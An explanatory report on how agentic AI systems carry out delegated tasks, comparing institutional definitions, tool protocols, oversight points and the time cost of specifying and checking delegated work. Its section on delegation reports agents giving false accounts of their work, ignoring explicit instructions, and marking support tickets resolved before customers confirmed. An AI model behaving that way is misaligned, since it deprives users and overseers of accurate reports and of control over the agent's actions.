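# Agentic AI systems that carry out delegated tasks: definitions and evidence

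## What happens when a task is handed to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out a sequence of actions towards a goal someone has set. An assistant is an AI system that supplies information, drafts or suggestions while a person carries out the task. Both usually run on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to text, and the same model can serve in either role. They differ in that an assistant's output goes to a reader, while some of an agent's output goes to other software, which then changes a record or makes a payment.

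The word "agent" was in use before language models. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an explainer for the French data protection authority, gives robot vacuum cleaners and computer-controlled video game characters as earlier examples. It dates a sharp rise in searches for "AI agent" and "agentic AI" to November 2024. These terms now nearly always refer to systems built around a language model. An agentic AI system is any system that runs on one or more AI agents, though some bodies use the phrase only for several agents working together.

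Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) report in their survey of the field, *Work Agents*, that as of late 2026 people hand agents work in software engineering, office administration, business operations and scientific research. With suitable supporting software, agents such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can continue a job over several days and sessions, and they do some of the checking and revising that people used to do. Handling a customer's refund request is a much smaller job, but it involves the same parts and cycle.

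### One refund, handled two ways

A customer writes to an online shop. Her new kettle does not heat, and she wants her money back.

If the shop uses an assistant, a worker opens the message and the assistant drafts a reply. The worker still has to find the order, check it against the refund rule, issue the refund, correct and send the draft, and close the case. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes the user's side of this arrangement, in which the model lists the steps and "you become its hands". Granados adds that a model without tools cannot see what is happening, so it fills the gaps by inference, and a wrong guess can mislead the user for hours.

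The shop can instead give the whole case to an agent as a delegated task, a piece of work with a goal and an end point. If nothing unusual comes up, the agent looks up the order, checks the refund rule, issues the refund, writes to the customer and closes the case without a worker's involvement.

### The parts of an agent

The language model picks the next step, but by itself it can only produce text. The scaffold, which is the ordinary software around the model, puts together the model's input text, runs the tools that the model calls, keeps the records and enforces the limits. Xu and colleagues call this software the harness, and treat the model and harness together as the agent.

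A tool is a function in another program that the scaffold can run at the model's request. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents with simulated customers of a fictional shop and a fictional airline. Later researchers found fault with its scoring and some of its tasks, as *J-tau* (2026) recounts, but its tools and rules are still a clear example of what a customer-service agent works with. The shop's agent has fifteen tools. Six only read data, for example to find a customer by name and postcode or to fetch an order. Seven write data, for example to cancel an order, change an address or file a return. One does arithmetic, and the last transfers the customer to a human worker.

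Some agents have a far broader tool, a computer with a browser, which they operate by clicking and typing. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the Singapore government agency IMDA, points out that such an agent can do anything a person could do at the same computer.

Memory comes in two kinds. Short-term memory is the running record of the case. The scaffold passes this record back to the model at every step because the model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Long-term memory is information stored after the case ends, such as a note that this customer prefers email.

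The agent also has instructions and permissions. Instructions are text describing the agent's role, the shop's procedures and the refund rule. Permissions determine which tools and records the agent may use. IMDA distinguishes the range of actions open to an agent from its autonomy, which is how far it decides for itself how to reach the goal. An agent that can only read orders may be free to investigate a complaint in any way it likes but unable to pay a refund, while another that can pay refunds may have to follow a script line by line.

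A limit on an agent can be set in the software or in the model's instructions, and the software enforces it more reliably. In τ-bench, the software rejects any payment method that is missing from the customer's profile, even if the model tries to use it. The airline's cancellation rules exist only as text, with a warning to the agent that the booking system will not check them, so a model that misreads the rules can cancel a ticket it should not. For that reason, IMDA advises organisations to block a tool outright instead of telling the model not to use it. Similarly, a shop that wants no automatic refund above $100 can enforce that limit more reliably with a cap in the payment tool than with a sentence in the instructions.

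### The cycle

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers, describes an agent simply as a model that uses tools in a loop and responds to the results. In the kettle example, the loop works roughly like this.

1. The scaffold gives the model the instructions, a description of each tool and the customer's message. This is how the agent "reads the goal".
2. The model works out a plan: identify the customer, find the order, check the rule, refund, reply, close. Nothing binds it to this plan.
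3. The model produces a tool call, a structured request with the name of a tool and the details it needs, here the order number. The scaffold runs it.
4. The result, in this case the order record, goes into the running record and back to the model.
5. The model revises the plan if the result calls for it. Suppose the customer wants the money on a new card. Under the τ-bench policy a refund may go only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card, so the agent has to go back to her and offer those.
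6. The loop repeats until the agent stops or asks. It may ask the customer for a missing detail, or hand the case to a worker, which is called escalation.

An agent needs rules for when to stop, because the model could otherwise retry a failing call indefinitely. According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, a run usually ends when the model gives a final answer with no further tool call, an error occurs, or the agent reaches a maximum number of turns.

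An agent's trajectory is the full record of what it read, did and produced on one task. *LifeMem* (2026), a study of how agents reuse experience, prints one from the τ-bench shop. A simulated customer gives his name and postcode and asks to return an electric kettle and a wall clock for a refund to a credit card. The agent makes three tool calls. The first looks up his customer number from his name and postcode, the second fetches the order, and the third files the return with the order number, two item numbers and the card. The agent then tells him it has requested the return.

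The shop policy that Yao and colleagues published requires the agent to list the details of any such change and get an explicit yes before making it, but the agent does not ask for this confirmation in the printed exchange. The customer had already named the order, the items and the card, so perhaps little was at stake. But the test's scoring would not catch the omission, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge, because it checks only the final state of the database and what the agent told the customer.

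An agent can also follow every step before the refund exists. Xu and colleagues distinguish an attempted action, an accepted call, a committed effect and a verified effect. For the kettle, the agent requests the refund (attempted action), the payment service acknowledges the request (accepted call), the refund is recorded in the shop's accounts (committed effect), and a person or system confirms that the right sum went to the right card (verified effect). In the τ-bench shop, a successful return call only changes the order's status to "return requested". The customer still has to send the goods back, so it would be false for the agent to tell her at that point that her money is on its way.

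### Tool calls and the Model Context Protocol

A shop's order system, payment provider and email service typically come from different companies, and developers once had to write a separate connection for each. In 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for such connections, which Darous calls the dominant standard for most uses of agentic AI. In July 2026 the project's maintainers reported that its main developer kits were being downloaded close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Automated software builds also generate downloads, so the figure is a poor guide to how many agents are in use, but it does show that developers have adopted the format.

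A program called a server offers a set of tools. The scaffold retrieves a list of them from the server, with each tool's name, plain-language description and expected inputs. The model picks a tool based on the descriptions, the scaffold sends the call, and the server returns a result. The payment companies Stripe and PayPal both run such servers with a tool that issues refunds, so the agent can refund the customer without special engineering.

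The protocol distinguishes two kinds of failed tool call. If the model calls a tool that does not exist, the server returns an error that the model can rarely fix. If the request is well formed but breaks a rule, such as by giving a date in the wrong format, the server returns an explanation. The specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), recommends that the scaffold pass this explanation to the model so that it can correct the request and try again. A refund tool could use this second kind of error to report that the shop has already refunded the order.

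The July 2026 version also allows a tool to pause partway. The server replies that it needs more input, such as a confirmation, and the scaffold gets that input and resends the call with it. The database company Supabase plans to use this to check with the user before a query deletes data. The same version dropped sessions, so the protocol no longer links one call to the next. If a tool opens a case and returns a case number, the model has to include that number in later calls.

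MCP connects an agent to its tools. Google's Agent2Agent protocol connects agents to one another, and OpenAI's Agentic Commerce Protocol handles purchases.

### What changes, and where a person can step in

In the kettle case, an assistant changes only the draft on the worker's screen. A bad draft can still do damage if the worker sends it unread, but a person takes every action that affects the customer or the accounts. An agent's effects build up step by step.

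| Step | With an assistant | With an agent | What the step changes | Where a person can step in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | The worker searches | The agent calls a read tool | Nothing | A manager limits which records the agent can read |
| Check the refund rule | The worker decides | The model compares the order with the rule | Nothing yet | A worker decides doubtful cases |
| Issue the refund | The worker pays | The agent calls a write tool | Money leaves the shop | The customer confirms the details; a worker approves the payment |
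| Write to the customer | The assistant drafts, the worker sends | The agent sends | The customer has the shop's word in writing | A worker reads the message first |
| Close the case | The worker closes it | The agent updates the record | The case leaves the queue | A worker audits closed cases; the customer complains |

In the refund row, the customer and the worker guard against different mistakes. The customer's confirmation catches misunderstandings, such as the wrong item or the wrong card. Only a worker's approval or a limit in the payment tool protects the shop against a refund that the rule forbids, since the customer is unlikely to object to being paid.

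The organisation chooses how often a worker should be involved. IMDA describes four levels. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment, and at the third only for critical ones, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, the agent acts alone and people at most audit its work afterwards. OpenAI suggests bringing in a person when the agent has failed repeatedly or is about to do something sensitive or irreversible, such as issuing a large refund. The Model Context Protocol specification states that a person "should" always be able to refuse a tool call. In technical standards, "should" marks a recommendation, so a developer can leave out this option and still follow the protocol.

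### Fixed workflows and agents

A shop could automate the kettle refund without an agent in the strict sense. A programmer writes the steps in advance. A language model sorts each incoming message into a category, and for refund requests, ordinary code fetches the order, compares the delivery date with the time limit, and either pays the refund or puts the case in a worker's queue. Anthropic calls this a workflow and reserves "agent" for systems in which the model directs its own steps and tool use.

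The workflow is probably the better choice for a broken kettle because it is cheaper and more predictable. It works less well when a request does not fit the branches the programmer foresaw. One simulated customer in τ-bench wants to return a water bottle and also exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's rules allow only one return or exchange per order. She wants to hear how much each option would save her and will take the larger saving. The agent has to notice the conflict, calculate the savings from each option ($54.04 for the return, $41.64 for the exchange), tell her both amounts, and file the return. A programmer could write a branch for this request, but not for every request like it.

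Anthropic warns that this flexibility raises costs and can let an early error compound through later steps. It advises developers to start with the simplest design that works and add complexity only when doing so improves results.

IMDA finds that most agentic systems in businesses combine fixed rules with some autonomy. At the shop, code might verify the customer's identity and send every refund above $100 to a worker, while the model handles the conversation and chooses tools between those steps. Whether such a system counts as an "agent" depends on the definition. OpenAI does not call software an agent if the model does not control the course of the work, whereas Anthropic counts even fixed workflows as "agentic systems".

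## How is agentic AI defined, and do the definitions agree?

Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about what counts as an agent, and so do others. IMDA acknowledges that there is "no consensus on what defines an agent", and public bodies in Europe have published at least half a dozen definitions since late 2025. Most of these definitions describe a system that pursues a goal and acts with some independence. They differ on whether looking something up counts as acting and, most of all, on whether "agentic AI" means one agent or several.

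### From thermostats to language models

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, defines an agent very broadly, as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. A thermostat qualifies, since it measures the temperature and switches on the heating. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) reprints this definition alongside six later ones.

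Two years later, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser added time and purpose. They defined an autonomous agent as one that acts "over time, in pursuit of its own agenda", and whose actions affect what it will sense later. That excludes a program that converts a file from one format to another and stops. A thermostat arguably still qualifies because the heat changes its next reading, though it is hard to describe a target temperature as the thermostat's own agenda.

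Shavit and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a stricter definition in 2023, under which agentic systems take actions that "consistently contribute towards achieving goals over an extended period of time", without anyone having specified their behaviour in advance. The last condition excludes the thermostat and the fixed refund workflow, since a programmer wrote every branch of the workflow. Because the actions must contribute "consistently", a system that often fails at its tasks counts as less agentic, so the definition measures competence as well as independence. Shavit and colleagues do not specify how long an "extended period" lasts.

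Other authors define agents partly by the technology they use. Masterman and colleagues (2024) call agents "language model-powered entities". *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), a guide from Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, defines an AI agent as an AI system that uses language models to meet a goal. These definitions exclude thermostats and robot vacuum cleaners. Read literally, though, the AEPD's definition includes any chatbot that somebody uses for a purpose.

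### Four dimensions

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade systems from 0 to 5 on each of four dimensions. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction. Efficacy is the capacity to perceive an environment and change it. Goal complexity covers how many steps, subgoals and trade-offs the system can handle, and generality is the range of tasks it can do. They adapted the autonomy scale from the one car engineers use for self-driving vehicles.

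| Grade | Autonomy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as a person dictates | No goal | No task in any domain |
| 1 | Does one task alone, the rest under direct oversight | One goal, pursued directly | One task, such as a single game |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while a person stays ready to take over | One goal, with a longer sequence of actions | A set of closely related tasks |
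| 3 | Does most tasks, but needs a person's input on critical decisions | Splits a goal into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does everything alone in certain circumstances | Balances and orders many subgoals | Most human cognitive domains |
| 5 | Does everything without oversight | Generates its own goals and interprets vague ones | All human cognitive tasks |

The efficacy score depends on how much the system can change and where it acts. The system may be able to change nothing, a little, a substantial amount or nearly everything. It may act in a simulation, in the real world through people (a "mediated" environment), or directly in the physical world. A system that can only observe scores 0 in every environment. A system with a small effect scores 1 in a simulation, 2 in a mediated environment and 3 in a physical one, and each step up in effect adds another point.

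The scheme gives these profiles to four real systems:

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The car scores higher than Claude on autonomy and efficacy but lower on generality, so the profiles don't produce a single ranking. ChatGPT-3.5, which could only write text, scores above AlphaGo on three of the four dimensions, although game-playing programs like AlphaGo are standard examples of agents in computer science. The two language models are now old, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that a system's profile changes when it gets new tools or a new setting.

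The efficacy scale fits office work badly. An agent that pays a refund through a payment service isn't acting in a simulation, through a person, or on a physical object. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel put Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 3 because it works mainly through people but can also affect the world through calls to other software. Those calls are what matters when an organisation hands over a task, but the grid has no separate column for them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grid as a first attempt that needs refining, and list reversibility and speed of action as possible additions.

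### One agent or several?

The OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, a working paper published in February 2026, compares existing definitions and maps their common features. According to the trade news site PPC Land, all 18 of the sources the paper reviewed mention objectives and outputs, but only four mention data. The sharpest dispute is over whether agentic AI means one agent or several. Much of the industry uses "AI agent" and "agentic AI" interchangeably, but the OECD separates them. Its summary, *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, describes an AI agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed to reach specific goals. "Agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents that divide up a complex objective and pursue it over long periods with little supervision.

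That second definition combines the number of agents with how long they work and how closely people watch them, but a system can have some of these features without the others. If a single coding agent works for days without supervision and without other agents, it is unclear from the OECD's wording what to call it.

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar distinction. Its *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025) illustrates agentic AI with a medical system in which one agent reads scans, one fetches patient records, one suggests diagnoses and one coordinates the other three. The EDPS judged in November 2025 that most practical applications were individual agents working under significant human oversight, and that these "cannot be considered Agentic AI". But the report's foreword applies the term to any AI system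 that can make decisions, act and achieve goals without constant human intervention, and does not mention multiple agents.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) defines agentic AI by its components. In January 2026, it wrote that developers create what the industry calls agentic AI when they connect a language model to tools such as databases, memory or an operating system. One model is enough under this definition, and the ICO treats combining several agents into a "multi-agent system" as optional.

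France's council on AI and digital affairs, CIANum, rejects the distinction between "AI agents" and "agentic AI". Its *Les intelligences artificielles à l’heure de la vague agentique* (2026) gives a single definition, a program that can make decisions or carry out actions by relying on AI models, and recommends "IA agentique" as the general term. The council worries that talk of "agents" reduces the debate to automation against human control, when many of these systems include human approval along the way. The Gouvernement du Québec distinguishes the terms differently, using "IA agentique" for the category and "agent d'IA" for one concrete system of that kind, in use for a particular purpose.

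In August 2026 Darous compared the definitions of French and other European institutions, and concluded that they generally seem to agree that agentic AI is a multi-agent system. The documents only partly support this conclusion. The EDPS takes this view, and Inria (2026), France's national research institute for digital technology, lists multi-agent collaboration among the characteristics that definitions share. But the AEPD's wording, as Darous quotes it, is "one or more agents", the CIANum makes no distinction, and the ICO's definition requires only a model with tools. Darous also presents a sentence as the ICO's definition of an AI agent, but the ICO wrote it about agents in computing generally, with automatic stock ordering as its example. The ICO's sentence refers to varying levels of "automation", where Darous's comparison has "autonomy".

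A separate word for groups of agents is useful because groups can fail in ways that one agent cannot. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which one agent invents an inventory figure and others order too much or too little stock based on it. The CIANum adds that two agents may interpret the same instruction differently and make contradictory decisions.

The number of agents in a system is a poor guide to what the system can do. A developer can often build the same refund service as one agent with several tools or as a coordinator with three helpers, and may switch between the two designs from one version to the next. A single agent with access to the company's bank account can also do more damage than a team of agents that only reads documents. For delegated tasks, it is therefore more useful to define agentic AI as having one or more agents, and to use "multi-agent system" when the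 number matters.

How common agentic AI appears to be depends heavily on the definition. Under the EDPS's narrow definition, almost nothing in use in late 2025 qualified. In January 2026, the ICO pointed to coding tools that programmers were already using. Sources also disagreed about how widespread multi-agent systems were, since IMDA described them as common that same month.

### Four systems put to the test

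Four products show where the definitions diverge. The first is a chatbot that can search the web before it answers. The second is a refund workflow in which a model sorts messages and ordinary code does the rest. The third is a coding agent that reads a program, edits it and runs tests until they pass. The fourth is a team in which one agent splits a software job among several other agents.

The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* finds broad agreement that an agent must take in input from its environment and carry out actions that may interact with or affect it, for example by issuing function calls (also called tool calls). This is a minimum condition, not a full definition. In the table, "unclear" means that the wording does not settle the case.

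| Definition and term | Chatbot with web search | Fixed workflow with a model | Single coding agent | Team of agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell and Norvig, "agent" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shavit and colleagues, "agentic AI system" | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes |
| AEPD, "AI agent" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| European Commission, minimum for an "AI agent" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| CIANum, "IA agentique" | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
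| ICO, "agentic AI" | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| OECD, "AI agent" | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Each member |
| OECD, "agentic AI" | No | No | No | Yes |
| EDPS, "agentic AI" | No | No | No | Yes |

The coding agent is the clearest case of the dispute over number: every definition admits it except the two that require several agents.

The definitions disagree on whether the chatbot's ability to search makes it agentic. A search is a tool call, so the Commission's minimum and the ICO's wording both cover it, and the EDPS uses ChatGPT's connection to search engines as an example of simple AI agents gaining tools. But a search normally changes nothing outside the conversation, and Inria, in a passage that Darous quotes, defines agentic AI by autonomy of action "rather than merely access to information", which would exclude the chatbot. Inria's definition suits delegated work better, because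 a person still has to act on the chatbot's answer.

The workflow, by contrast, pays out money and so has more effect on the world than the chatbot, but its model only sorts messages. Definitions based on what a system does tend to include it, while those based on who chose the steps tend to exclude it. The ICO's description supports both readings, since it counts any computing system that uses a model's agentic capability but also contrasts agentic AI with traditional software that follows a fixed route.

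### Old products under a new name

Loose definitions make it easy for companies to relabel chatbots as agents. The ICO observed companies using "AI agents" for chatbots that run on a language model but have no connection to external tools, and it excluded those products from its report. The AEPD's one-sentence definition would not exclude them. The ICO also warned that marketing terms can differ from the definitions in scientific literature.

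Some of the confusion over the word "agent" predates the current interest in agentic AI. "Conversational agent" is an established term for software that talks with its user, whether or not it can do anything else. Darous points out that people once called Siri and Alexa "voice assistants" and increasingly call similar tools conversational agents, although the tools still offer somewhat comparable functions.

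The term "agentic AI" can also cover traditional automation. The CIANum publishes a five-degree scale of agentic AI whose first degree is software that follows fixed rules, such as invoice-entry programs and a car's cruise control. These would not meet the council's own definition, which requires AI models, but a company selling twenty-year-old automation could cite the scale in good faith to call its products agentic.

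Sales targets give companies another reason to call their products agents. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that the software company Salesforce set out in 2024 to deploy "one billion agents" by the end of 2025. Such a target is hard to interpret without a rule for what counts as one agent. You can classify most doubtful products by asking whether the model can call a tool that changes something and whether the model determines when to call it.

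### A threshold or a scale

Regulators who attach duties to "AI agents" and researchers who want to count them must be able to decide whether each product qualifies. A definition with a threshold lets them do this. Companies can check in advance whether their products meet the threshold, and an authority can refuse to classify a chatbot as an agent if only its name has changed.

When a definition draws a line between agentic and other AI, two nearly identical products can fall under different rules, and a developer may be able to cross the line by merging two agents into one. A small change in the definition can also remove most of a researcher's sample. Raji and Bashir (2026), in *Towards Agentic AI Governance*, began their literature review with about 995 papers on AI governance. They dropped 552 on autonomous devices such as cars and drones, then 389 on generative, conversational and traditional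 AI, which left 54. Many of the excluded papers no doubt had little to do with agents under any definition. But Russell and Norvig count self-driving cars as agents, and Waymo's car has the highest autonomy grade of the four systems that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel profiled.

Survey figures on adoption also depend on how the survey defines an agent. According to PPC Land, the 2025 developer survey by the programming site Stack Overflow defined agents as software that can operate with "minimal to no direct human intervention". Under that definition, a programmer who approves each of a coding agent's commands could reasonably answer that they don't use agents.

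The argument for defining agentic AI by degrees is that systems above any cutoff vary widely. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel argue that without gradations, rules will treat very different systems alike, creating needless barriers for some and dangerous gaps in oversight for others. They add that the same model can have a very different profile depending on its tools and surroundings. Grading each deployment would capture differences that a label on the model would miss.

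Grading costs a regulator more work. Someone has to assess every deployment, and do it again when the organisation adds a tool. There is no standard way to measure autonomy, as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel acknowledge, and the published scales measure different things:

- The OECD's four levels, as PPC Land describes them, depend on who decides about an action. The system may only recommend it, wait for approval, go ahead unless a person steps in, or act entirely alone.
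- The CIANum's five degrees track the technology as well as the human role. They run from fixed rules through document analysis, workflows with human validation and semi-autonomous systems to full autonomy, which the council says nobody has reached.
- A scale from the AI company Hugging Face, which Darous recommends for systems built on language models, begins where a model's output directs a workflow and ends where the system coordinates several agents.

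A refund agent might pay up to $100 on its own and ask a worker to approve anything larger. On the OECD's scale, this agent is at the top level when it refunds a kettle that cost less than $100, and two levels lower when it refunds a washing machine that cost more. On the CIANum's scale, it is probably at the third or fourth degree in both cases. Readers therefore can't interpret a statement that a company runs "level 3 agents" unless it names the scale.

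Grading agency on a scale does not remove the need for thresholds. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something with no goal, or no influence on its environment, is not an agent, so their scales have a cut-off at the bottom. A researcher who wants to count agents still has to choose a cut-off, and would probably choose a higher one.

The EU's AI Act mixes the two approaches. It neither defines AI agents nor gives them a separate category. The European Commission considers agents covered by the law's existing definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model. A model's autonomy and tool use can then help determine whether it counts as posing systemic risk. However, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission’s preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question*, reports that the lawmaker Sergey Lagodinsky warned that the definition of an AI system may not capture agents' autonomous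 actions.

A simpler option for researchers is to record, for each system, whether the model chooses the steps, what its tool calls can change, how many agents there are and which actions need a person's approval. Anyone can then apply the OECD's or the ICO's definition to the same data and count the systems that qualify under each. Answers to a survey that asks only "do you use AI agents?" cannot be reclassified this way.

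## How does delegating a task differ from getting help with it?

The same product can help with one task and take over the next. A programmer might ask a coding agent to explain an error message, then ask it to fix the error. Whether a task was delegated depends on what the person and the system each did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) describes delegation as a transfer of the authority to carry out a task. Delegation also leaves much of the method to the agent, since a request to "fix this code" does not list the steps.

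### Three tests

Delegating a task usually differs from getting help with it in who carries out the steps, who decides that the task is finished, and whether the system changes anything outside the conversation.

The two versions of the kettle refund differ clearly on the first question because the worker carries out the steps in one and the agent does in the other. A worker who must approve the agent's payment can block that step but does not carry it out.

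The assistant's user also decides when to stop, because the assistant does nothing more until the user asks again. An agent decides when to stop, and the user learns only afterwards whether the work was complete. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit post by someone whose agent reported updating 15 files when it had missed one. Another user measured an agent on how quickly it resolved support tickets, and it began marking tickets as resolved before customers had confirmed the fix.

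When a system can change things outside the conversation, a mistake can do more harm before anyone reads the output. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent that runs parts of a high-performance computing centre and may restart a service.

The three tests don't always agree:

| Case | Who carries out the steps? | Who decides it is finished? | Any change outside the conversation? |
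|---|---|---|---|
| Refund with an assistant | The worker | The worker | Not by the system |
| Code completion in an editor | Mostly the programmer | The programmer | Yes, once the programmer accepts a line |
| Research report from a system that runs its own searches | The system | The system | No |
| Refund with an agent | The system | The system | Yes |

Code completion changes a file, but it is still help, because the programmer decides what the program should do and when it is complete. The research report is harder to classify because the answer depends on where the task begins and ends. A user who wanted only a report delegated the whole task, while a user who will read the report before choosing a supplier got help with a larger task.

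Sources also differ on whether delegating a task transfers responsibility for it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) includes the transfer of responsibility and accountability in its definition of delegation. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) describes workplaces where the AI system executes the task but a person remains responsible for the result and so has a strong reason to check it.

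### From doing the steps to specifying and checking

Someone who delegates a task does less during it, and more before and after it, than someone who gets help with it. Before the agent starts, the person has to describe the goal, the limits on what the agent may do, and what a finished result looks like. Afterwards, the person has to check whether the result fits that description.

In *Management as AI superpower*, published in One Useful Thing, business professor Ethan Mollick compares these instructions to documents that other fields use to hand over work, such as a film director's shot list. He recommends that they also state which interim results the person wants to see and what the agent should check before it reports back. For the broken kettle, a worker might tell the agent to refund only to the original card, and to close the case only after the payment service confirms that it has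 sent the money. To write that, the worker has to know that a payment service can accept a refund request before paying it.

Mollick taught a class in which students, few of whom had ever written code, used agents and assistants to create start-ups in four days. He estimates that they got about ten times as far as earlier students did in a semester, and he credits their experience in management and in their own fields. This is a teacher's impression, and we can't tell from it how much of the progress came from the students' expertise and how much from the tools.

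AI tools do not always change the mix of tasks people do. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) cites a large field experiment in which knowledge workers saved time but showed no detectable change in the tasks they did. It also cites a two-year study of code completion in which developers moved towards core coding and away from project management. This shift is unsurprising, because code completion leaves the programmer in charge of each step.

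Checking an agent's work can take longer than doing the task yourself. Mittal and colleagues collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to pick out failures of delegation. One user in the data "babysits" most of an agent's actions and finds that this takes several times as long as doing the work by hand. The study found 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. The largest category, at 15.4%, was agents that kept running without making progress. Agents that ignored an explicit instruction made up 13.0% of the reports, and agents that gave a false account of what they had done made up 10.3%. Careful instructions would not have prevented the last two kinds of failure, so the user still has to check the work.

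These percentages measure what people post about. When the researchers showed written failure scenarios to 73 experienced users, the failures these users had encountered most often did not match the most common ones on Reddit.

The 73 users also rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. Only 14 to 17 people rated each type of failure, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, people who look only quickly at an agent's output will tend to catch the less serious mistakes.

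### When delegation saves time

A simplified calculation shows when specifying and checking take less time than doing the work. Suppose a task has n steps and each would take a person h minutes. Specifying the task takes F minutes and checking the result takes V minutes, however many steps there are. The person does something else while the agent runs, so the waiting time costs nothing. Delegation then saves time when

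n × h > F + V, which means n > (F + V) / h.

If specifying a task takes 10 minutes, checking the result takes 15 and each step takes 5, delegation saves time on tasks with more than (10 + 15) / 5 = 5 steps.

Some attempts fail. Suppose that checking always reveals the failure and the person then does the whole task by hand. If this happens in a share q of attempts, delegation takes F + V + q × n × h minutes on average, and the condition becomes

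n > (F + V) / (h × (1 − q)).

With q = 0.4, the threshold rises to 25/3, or about 8.3, so delegation saves time only on tasks with more than 8 steps.

| Steps | By hand | Delegated, no failures | Delegated, 40% redone by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 min | 25 min | 35 min |
| 8 | 40 min | 25 min | 41 min |
| 9 | 45 min | 25 min | 43 min |
| 20 | 100 min | 25 min | 65 min |

The most doubtful assumption is that 20 steps take no longer to check than 5. Suppose instead that each step takes 3 minutes to check. With 40% of attempts redone, redoing adds an average of 2 minutes per step, for a total of 5 minutes, the same as doing the step by hand. The request takes another 10 minutes, so delegation never saves time, however long the task. Checking can outweigh the savings in practice too. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) reports that automation slowed people's work by 17.7%, largely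 because of verification and debugging.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) analyse a similar routine in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks. An expert tries the model, reviews its output, and does the task by hand if no output is good enough. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates the time saved with GPT-5, a 2025 model. The expert needs 404 minutes to do a task alone and 109 to review a draft, which the model writes in about 4.5 minutes. Reviewers preferred GPT-5's work to the expert's 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61%, the average time per task is about 360 minutes, which saves only 44. Even if every draft were acceptable, review time would limit the expert to working at most 3.6 times as fast.

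Better models improve the result of this calculation. Mollick repeats it for GPT-5.2, whose work matched or beat the experts' 72% of the time, and estimates an average saving of three hours on a seven-hour task. Part of the gain arises because the 72% figure counts ties as successes, while the 39% figure does not.

None of these calculations includes the time it takes to fix errors that the person misses. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a financial brief containing two wrong figures. One checks the draft against the companies' filings, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst looks faster, but somebody else will have to deal with the errors. Lijo proposes dividing the time a tool saves by the number of extra errors it lets through. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through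 three more errors per hundred tasks is worth using only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix.

In Huang and colleagues' model, the worker chooses how much to check the AI system's work. In their example, the worker succeeds at a task 75% of the time and the AI system 65%. Delegating without any checks lowers the success rate to 65%. If the worker catches every AI error and redoes those tasks, the success rate rises to about 91%. But checking takes effort, and the employer may lose more from a failure than the worker does, so a worker who is bad at checking may sensibly skip it. In the model, a small difference in checking ability can switch a worker from one approach to another. Huang and colleagues derived this result mathematically for rational workers and did not test it by observing people at work.

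### The same request to an assistant and an agent

Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, apply similar reasoning to Search and Computer, two products from the AI company Perplexity. Search answers questions and cites its sources. Computer, released in February 2026, is an agent that can browse, write code, create documents and use outside services.

In their model, each task has a fixed cost plus a cost per step. The agent has the higher fixed cost, because the user must specify the task and review the output, and the lower cost per step. It becomes the cheaper choice when the number of steps exceeds

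(agent's fixed cost − assistant's fixed cost) / (assistant's cost per step − agent's cost per step).

This threshold reduces to (F + V) / h if asking the assistant and the agent's steps both cost the user nothing, although that simpler formula was for a person working alone rather than one who already has an assistant. In the paper's worked example, the agent has a fixed cost of 18 and a cost of 1 per step, while the assistant has a fixed cost of 1 and a cost of 17 per step, so the agent has the lower total cost above 1.06 steps. The model doesn't account for failed attempts. If users had to redo 40% of the agent's tasks with the assistant, the threshold would rise to about 1.9 steps.

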